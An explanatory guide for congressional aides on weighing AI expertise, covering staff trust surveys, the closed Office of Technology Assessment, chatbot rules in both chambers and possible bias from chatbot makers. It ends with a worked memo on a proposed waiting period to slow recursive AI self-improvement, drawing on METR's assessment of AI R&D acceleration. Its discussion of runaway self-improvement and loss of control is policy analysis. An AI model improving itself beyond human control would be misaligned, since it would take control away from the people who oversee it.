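In March 2019 the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who do lobbying and public affairs work, surveyed 173 congressional and federal agency staff with the polling firm Morning Consult. These are the shares who trusted each source for policy information, according to the Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019):

| Source | Share who trust it |
|---|---|
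| GAO | 90% |
| CRS | 88% |
| Federal agencies | 86% |
| Trade associations | About 80% |
| Think tanks | 79% |
| Lobbyists | 61% |

Only 87 of the 173 respondents worked for Congress. The other 86 worked for federal agencies, which can't ask CRS for a memo, and the council pooled the two groups in these figures. Their answers can differ a lot. For example, 79 percent of the congressional staff trusted information from major companies, compared with 59 percent of the agency staff. The council gives a margin of error of 7 points for the whole sample, but for 87 people it would be about 10, too wide to distinguish trust in CRS from trust in trade associations with much confidence. At least for companies, the score also combines people with "some" trust and people with "a lot." The council's members benefit from a finding that trade associations are trustworthy.

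Furnas's survey is better evidence that CRS is acceptable to both parties, because aides' politics were much less related to their trust in CRS than to their trust in think tanks. But aides who trust CRS may not call it. The senior aides Kirshenbaum interviewed were more inclined to ask a colleague or search the web.

### The office Congress closed

Congress once had its own adviser for questions like these, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A 1972 law created the office, which began work in 1974 under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Its staff wrote about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests.

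Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and stopped funding the office the next year, saving about $22 million annually. They argued that other bodies could do the work and that the reports took too long. Some also thought OTA leaned toward the Democrats, partly because it had criticized Ronald Reagan's missile defense plans. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could bring the office back by funding it again.

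Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that it should. He writes for the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, and says that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357 in all. He argues that OTA gave members a good source on new technology other than the industry. Ban and colleagues' finding that committees didn't replace OTA with outside researchers gives his argument some support.

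One argument against reviving OTA is that it would be too slow. Its big studies could take two years, and a study of AI models that took that long would describe products that no longer exist. OTA could still be useful on questions that change more slowly, such as how to license testers. GAO has also taken over some of OTA's work since 1995. Congress asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study the problem, and in 2019 the Academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office instead of reviving OTA.

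The Belfer Center, which wants a new science support body, expects opponents to say that Congress was built for generalists and that outside experts are plentiful. It replies that few people think Congress handles science and technology well. That is true, but it doesn't show that bad advice is the reason. Cruz blocked the AI Safety Board bill over how much power the board would have, and no technical study would have settled that question for him.

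California has a narrower model that may suit AI better. Its Health Benefits Review Program, based at the University of California, analyzes health insurance bills for the legislature, usually within 60 days. Insurers fund it through a compulsory fee, so they can't withdraw the money if they dislike a result. The legislators interviewed for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* unanimously thought that setting up and expanding agencies like this was the most effective and feasible way to get more evidence into lawmaking. A similar fee on the largest AI developers could pay for quick analyses of AI bills, though the developers would presumably fight over who appointed the analysts.

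### Introducing offices to researchers

Somebody could introduce offices to scientists instead of building an agency. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested this in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), which they believe was the first randomized trial of its kind in Congress. In 2019 they randomly divided 96 congressional offices into two groups. For one group, a trained associate asked staff what they were working on in child and family policy, matched them with researchers who knew the subject, and set up meetings. The other group got publicly available research materials. The team also randomly divided 226 researchers, training some to work with Congress and giving the rest standard materials.

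Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 mentioned research. Offices that met researchers were no more likely to introduce a bill on children and families, but about 23 percent more of them introduced one that mentioned research. They also rated research 7 percent more valuable for understanding issues. Their view of its value for directly shaping policy or defending a position didn't change detectably.

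The result on bills is stronger because it doesn't depend on what staff say about themselves to people who have just helped them. But Crowley and colleagues counted any bill that cited evidence, reported statistics or called for a new study. They didn't check whether the evidence was sound or the bill described it correctly, and they didn't test whether aides got better at telling good experts from bad ones. The team that ran the program also evaluated it.

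Research language is easy to fake, too. Two of the trial's leaders wrote in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, that federal behavioral health bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times more likely to become law. The sponsors of those bills may have been better prepared, but an advocate who reads the finding still has a reason to add "evidence-based" throughout a draft.

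Whoever matched offices with AI researchers would have a lot of power. An organizer could introduce an office only to people who study loss of control, or only to people who study biased algorithms, and truthfully call them all leading researchers. An aide who uses a service like this should ask for two researchers who disagree.

### Who pays for the training

Aides can also learn enough about AI to ask everyone else better questions. On August 10–12, 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI brought congressional staff to California for a boot camp. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions on subjects including data, chips, health care, energy and AI agents. One hour was on making AI safe and robust, and another was on governance. No session title mentions losing control of AI, although the boot camp took place three weeks after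 OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. The speakers may well have discussed the subject anyway.

Most of the speakers were academics, but industry had some of the best slots. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke at the second night's dinner alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. According to their biographies in the program, Li also runs an AI company and Rice sits on the board of another. John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, spoke on the last evening. The university also has a stake. In its welcome letter, it told staff that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research.

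The teaching may still be sound, and three days with Stanford's faculty would help most aides. But an aide should ask who is paying for the flights, the hotel and the institute's own research. House and Senate staff have to disclose travel that a private sponsor pays for, so she can also look up who paid for colleagues' earlier trips.

Training inside Congress raises the same question. In February 2026 the House began offering official lessons in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, taught by Microsoft, according to *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Wilson, 2026). A company is well placed to teach people how to use its own product, but it has little reason to spend much time on when not to use it. Aubrey Wilson, who works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan group that trains staff with philanthropic money, asked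 Congress for $1 million to open an independent training office with a staff of six.

### Chatbots as advisers

Most aides will never attend a boot camp, but they can ask a chatbot. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* and Tews (2026), in *Can Congress Use AI?*, an interview with Wilson, describe rules that differ between the chambers:

| | House | Senate |
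|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbots | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini |
| Examples of what is off limits | Deepfakes; using constituents' personal information | Entering personal or physical security information |
| Who decides the rest | A manager must approve uses such as drafting a member's talking points | Each office |

Before March 2026, Senate aides could use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive material. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explains that the new approvals let aides enter official Senate data. Neither chamber publishes its full policy. The Senate had not approved Claude as of June. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among AI models, so unless the rules have changed, Senate aides can't officially use the top-ranked model. They also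 can't check the three approved chatbots in the easiest way, by asking a rival company's best model.

The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. Most staff said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has gone further than most by requiring training and making unannounced checks. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, State Senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write legislation.

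Staff told the Post that chatbots sometimes invent bills. CRS has also found them unreliable. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bill summaries over two years, and that fewer than 3 percent met its standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). But some of those models must now be old, and FedScoop doesn't report how many first drafts by human analysts would have met them. CRS planned to test five newer tools next.

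### When a chatbot's maker has a stake

Even an accurate chatbot would be an odd adviser on AI law, because the company that makes it has its own position on what the law should be. For example, an aide might well use ChatGPT to draft questions for the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes it.

An AI company can bias its model's advice without intending to. It chooses what the model learns from and which answers to reward in training, and its staff may sincerely think their employer's policy is the sensible middle position. The model has also learned from public writing, which includes many company blog posts, and it may lean toward whatever answer the question implies. Copilot can't see Senate files unless the user puts them into the prompt, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. An aide who pastes in a lobbyist's handout and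 asks for a summary gets the lobbyist's argument back in a tidier form.

Any slant in a model's advice would also spread widely. If hundreds of offices ask the same three or four models which experts to invite, they may all end up with the same famous names and would then appear to have reached the same view independently.

Developers test their models for partisan bias. In November 2025 Anthropic published a method that gives a model paired requests, such as essays for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the answers. It scored its own models and its competitors'. Copilot in the House refuses to criticize parties or politicians. But a model can treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still favor its maker on licensing, since support for licensing doesn't follow party lines.

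An aide can adapt the paired method in an afternoon. She writes ten questions on which the company has taken a public position and asks the chatbot for the best case on each side. A colleague who doesn't know which side the company is on picks the stronger answer in each pair. If the chatbot has no lean and the two sides have equally good arguments, the company's side should win about five times. It would win nine or more about 1 percent of the time and seven or more about 17 percent of the time, so a 7–3 result is weak evidence of a lean.

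A lopsided score could also mean that the company is right. To check, House staff can put the same questions to a competitor's chatbot, including one about Anthropic's disputed threshold of 10^25 calculations. If Claude makes a better case for the threshold than ChatGPT does, and ChatGPT makes a better case for OpenAI's positions, the companies' interests are probably affecting the answers. This won't work on questions where the companies all want the same thing, such as whether they may train models on copyrighted books without paying. For those, staff need a source that doesn't sell AI, such as CRS, which takes their questions.

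## Writing a recommendation when experts still disagree

A CRS analyst can explain a dispute, but the aide still has to tell her boss what to do about it. Suppose that in early December 2026 she has one afternoon to advise on Dario Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He published it on November 30 in an early outline for legislation, so she has no bill text to check.

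### Taking the proposal apart

Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he says models can't yet build their successors without human help but may be able to "in the near future." The wait would cover only work that makes future frontier models more capable, so a company could apparently still sell its new model in the meantime.

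The proposal rests on four claims:

- AI is already speeding up AI research (a present fact).
- The speed-up will feed on itself until people can't control it (a forecast).
- A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow the loop enough to matter (a forecast about the remedy).
- The extra safety is worth the slower progress (a value judgement).

The staffer spends most of her time on the first and third claims, because nobody can settle the second in an afternoon and the fourth is for her boss to decide.

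### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result.

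Their main public measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests. The answer depends heavily on how they analyze it:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tests are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

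METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The qualification about well-specified tasks is easily lost. AP (2026) introduced the finding by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago." The aide copies the version with the qualification into her notes and adds that the evaluators examined only one company.

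Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes the evaluators' concession that readers have to rely on their judgment "much more than would be ideal." Anthropic's reason is believable, because publishing methods for faster AI research is dangerous, but a company guarding trade secrets would give the same reason.

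Anthropic's statements also need careful reading. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document added that the total speedup might plausibly exceed 2. The evaluators used figures in the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches it when Anthropic observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current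 models. An advocate who says Anthropic has admitted to observing a doubling is therefore wrong.

Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment. She thinks the observed pace has already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion may depend on the baseline, since Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, and doubling a slow pace is easier than doubling the fastest one. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Both findings belong in the memo's background, because visitors will tend to quote only one.

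### The best case for doubt

A skeptic can argue that there was one jump and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is very worried about the trend but accepts that public models alone fit a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, but outsiders can't test those models.

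The more useful objection concerns the cause of the current speed-up. The evaluators guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it, and they were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for *training* was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the computing power that researchers use for *experiments*. A company has a strong reason to buy more of it when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test.

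His calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If only labor grows, it has to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress. If labor and computing power grow together, each has to double, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain. Applying that share to the evaluators' 80 percent gives 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He accepts that progress has sped up. He also assumes that AI made the extra computing power worth buying, so his argument supports a different rule better than it supports less concern. He thinks it favors limits on research computing power.

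Forecasts of AI progress are more doubtful than claims about its current pace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress without being stopped by a shortage of computing power, the strongest versions of the argument that such a shortage would prevent a speedup are wrong. But a shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls runaway progress "far from inevitable." Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes full self-improvement as "not inevitable." Cotra warns that naively extrapolating the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

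Some of the most striking numbers measure staff productivity. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025, and staff told the evaluators in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Neither figure means that models improve eight or 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

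### Which of the other signals help

The aide now checks the remaining signals. If her meeting log shows that every visitor on this subject came from a large developer or an investor, she phones a smaller company. She learns little from her sources' politics, because most of the sources are technical researchers rather than party think tanks.

Track records help more than she expected. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli uses, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, so the evaluators had not set out to find this result. In May, METR (2026) also rejected Anthropic's evidence that the risk from an earlier model was very low, even though it agreed with that conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." This record makes her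 more willing to trust the evaluators' judgement about evidence she can't see.

The dispute over Amodei's motives has little bearing on the first claim, because he didn't make the estimate. The evaluators took no payment from Anthropic, though they used its models for free. Counting experts adds almost no evidence here, because Cotra, Davidson and Mowshowitz were all interpreting the same public assessment when they wrote about how close AI may be to automating its own research. The staffer therefore counts that assessment once.

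She does find one randomized trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial covered only one task and had no group working without AI. But a waiting period would also leave researchers with an older model, so the trial is more relevant to that remedy than to the dispute over the doubling.

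Before four o'clock she emails Anthropic to ask when most of its employees got access to each new model, and asks Tadepalli what AI share would make him support the wait. She also asks CRS how existing waiting periods work, such as the 30 days companies usually have to wait before a large merger. The memo will list any questions still unanswered by evening as open.

### What sixty days would buy

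A company can continue its research with its previous model during the wait. If a new model makes all research 20 percent faster, researchers who keep the old one for 60 days do what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model makes them 1.8 times as fast, they lose about 27. The rule therefore slows a company most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei thinks the loop is most dangerous.

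*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a waiting period over several generations of AI models, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal wouldn't delay superintelligence that long.

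This finding changes the aide's judgement most, because she began the afternoon thinking the case for waiting depended on whether AI had doubled the pace of research. Even if it has, waiting may gain about four months. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speedup came from extra computing power, withholding the new model would probably gain less.

A four-month delay also weakens the case against the rule, because it postpones the benefits of AI by only about as much as the dangers. To argue that the rule would be ruinous, opponents would need to show that a foreign rival could overtake American companies within those four months. The four-month estimate comes from one forecasting model and concerns only a date, and nobody has measured how much safety developers could add in the extra time.

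### Deciding without settling the dispute

Suppose waiting costs 1 unit and might avert a harm of 20 units. Waiting is worth it if the chance of averting the harm is above 5 percent, because 5 percent of 20 is 1.

| Chance that waiting averts the harm | Average harm averted | After subtracting the cost | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | −0.6 | No |
| 10% | 2 | +1 | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | +3 | Yes |
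| 60% | 12 | +11 | Yes |

If the rule is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 5 percent, the aide doesn't need to decide between experts who put the risk at 10 percent and 60 percent, because both estimates support the rule. Estimates of 2 percent and 20 percent are much closer together but lead to different recommendations. If she has an hour left, she should spend it on a disagreement like that one, where the estimates fall on both sides of 5 percent.

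The staffer has to distinguish the chance of catastrophe from the chance that waiting would prevent it. Suppose waiting would prevent one such catastrophe in ten. An expert who puts the danger at 60 percent then sees a 6 percent chance of averting it and still supports the rule. An expert who puts the danger at 10 percent sees a 1 percent chance and opposes the rule, unless the harm is more than 100 times the cost.

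The wait could also cause harm by letting a less careful rival take the lead. If the wait has a 10 percent chance of averting a harm and a 3 percent chance of causing one just as large, the net chance is 7 percent and the rule still passes. If the chance of causing harm is 6 percent, the net chance falls to 4 percent and the rule fails.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

The probabilities in an expected-harm calculation are invented, and an aide who puts "5 percent" in a memo may find her boss quoting it on television as a scientific result. Whoever chooses the size of the harm can also choose the answer. An advocate can justify almost any rule by counting extinction as a million units of harm, and an opponent can reject almost any rule by assigning a similar number to losing to China.

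A recommendation without numbers still depends on guesses. A member who opposes the wait is judging that its chance of preventing harm is too small to justify it, even if nobody states how small. So the aide asks what her boss would have to believe to support the wait. If the harm would be five times as bad as the wait, the wait must have at least a 20 percent chance of preventing it. If the harm would be 100 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. If the advice is the same for every ratio her boss finds reasonable, the exact figures don't matter. If the advice changes, the aide should write in the memo that the choice depends on the member's values, and she can leave the arithmetic in her own notes.

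### Options that hold up under either view

A worried expert and a skeptical one can sometimes support the same step for different reasons. Congress could require each leading developer to tell a government tester, in confidence, when most of its employees get a new model and how much faster its research has gone since. These reports would give the worried expert an early warning and the skeptic data that might prove him right. Anthropic could share the evidence it redacted without giving it to competitors. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, but a committee could ask for a confidential briefing first.

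Another candidate is a short compulsory wait that could be lengthened later. Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait, according to Reuters. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait produces 29 percent of the longer wait's delay and is 23 percent as long. Starting with a short wait would also force Congress to define which models count and what "helping to build the next one" means before it urgently needed a longer wait. Without clear definitions, a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, so that no single model was much stronger, or by relabeling its work as safety research.

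Being wrong about the risk does less harm under these options than under a fixed 90-day wait or no rule at all. The options will still draw fair objections. Someone who thinks the loop could run away in 2027 will object that 14 days is too short to do much and that reporting slows nobody down, while someone who sees no danger will object to the paperwork.

### What it costs to ask for more evidence

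Asking for another study feels safe, particularly to staff who are already slightly more willing to help stop a bill than to propose one. Suppose the aide thinks the experts who estimate 2 percent and 20 percent are equally likely to be right. Her estimate is then 11 percent, and supporting the rule now is worth 0.11 × 20 − 1 = 1.2 units. If a perfect study told her who was right, she would support the rule only if the 20 percent estimate was correct, and would gain 3 units half the time, or 1.5 on average.

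The study is therefore worth 0.3 units before counting the delay. If the rule's costs and benefits are spread evenly over the next two years, a six-month study loses a quarter of the 1.5 units, leaving about 1.1, which is less than the 1.2 from acting now. A three-month study leaves about 1.3, which is more. The break-even delay is just under five months for a perfect study and shorter for a real one.

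Waiting the few weeks until the new Congress meets would do almost no harm, because the rule has no realistic chance of becoming law before then. She can use the time to follow up on the unanswered emails. After that, she should agree to a delay only if someone names the evidence that is coming, the date it will arrive, and the result that would change the vote.

### The memo

> Staff recommends supporting a 14-day wait for all leading developers before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Regulators should be able to extend the wait to 60–90 days if independent evaluators confirm that AI is speeding up research at several companies, but staff would not endorse a fixed 60–90 days without bill text. Experts disagree about the cause of recent progress and where it leads. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast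 as before on tasks with clear answers, mostly because of AI, while one critic credits AI with less than half of the speed-up. Some experts fear runaway progress within a year or so, and others expect limited computing power to slow it. One forecast suggests that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Supporters want that time for safety work, while opponents fear losing ground to China. Staff read the public findings, Anthropic's statements and the main criticisms, but could not see the evidence Anthropic redacted and did not check progress at other companies or how far behind Chinese developers are. This advice assumes that you would accept slightly slower progress for a small chance of preventing a much greater harm, which is your judgement to make. Staff would advise a longer wait if the redacted evidence, or data from a second company, showed the pace still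 rising, and would advise against any wait if the speed-up had faded or a foreign rival could take the lead during the delay.
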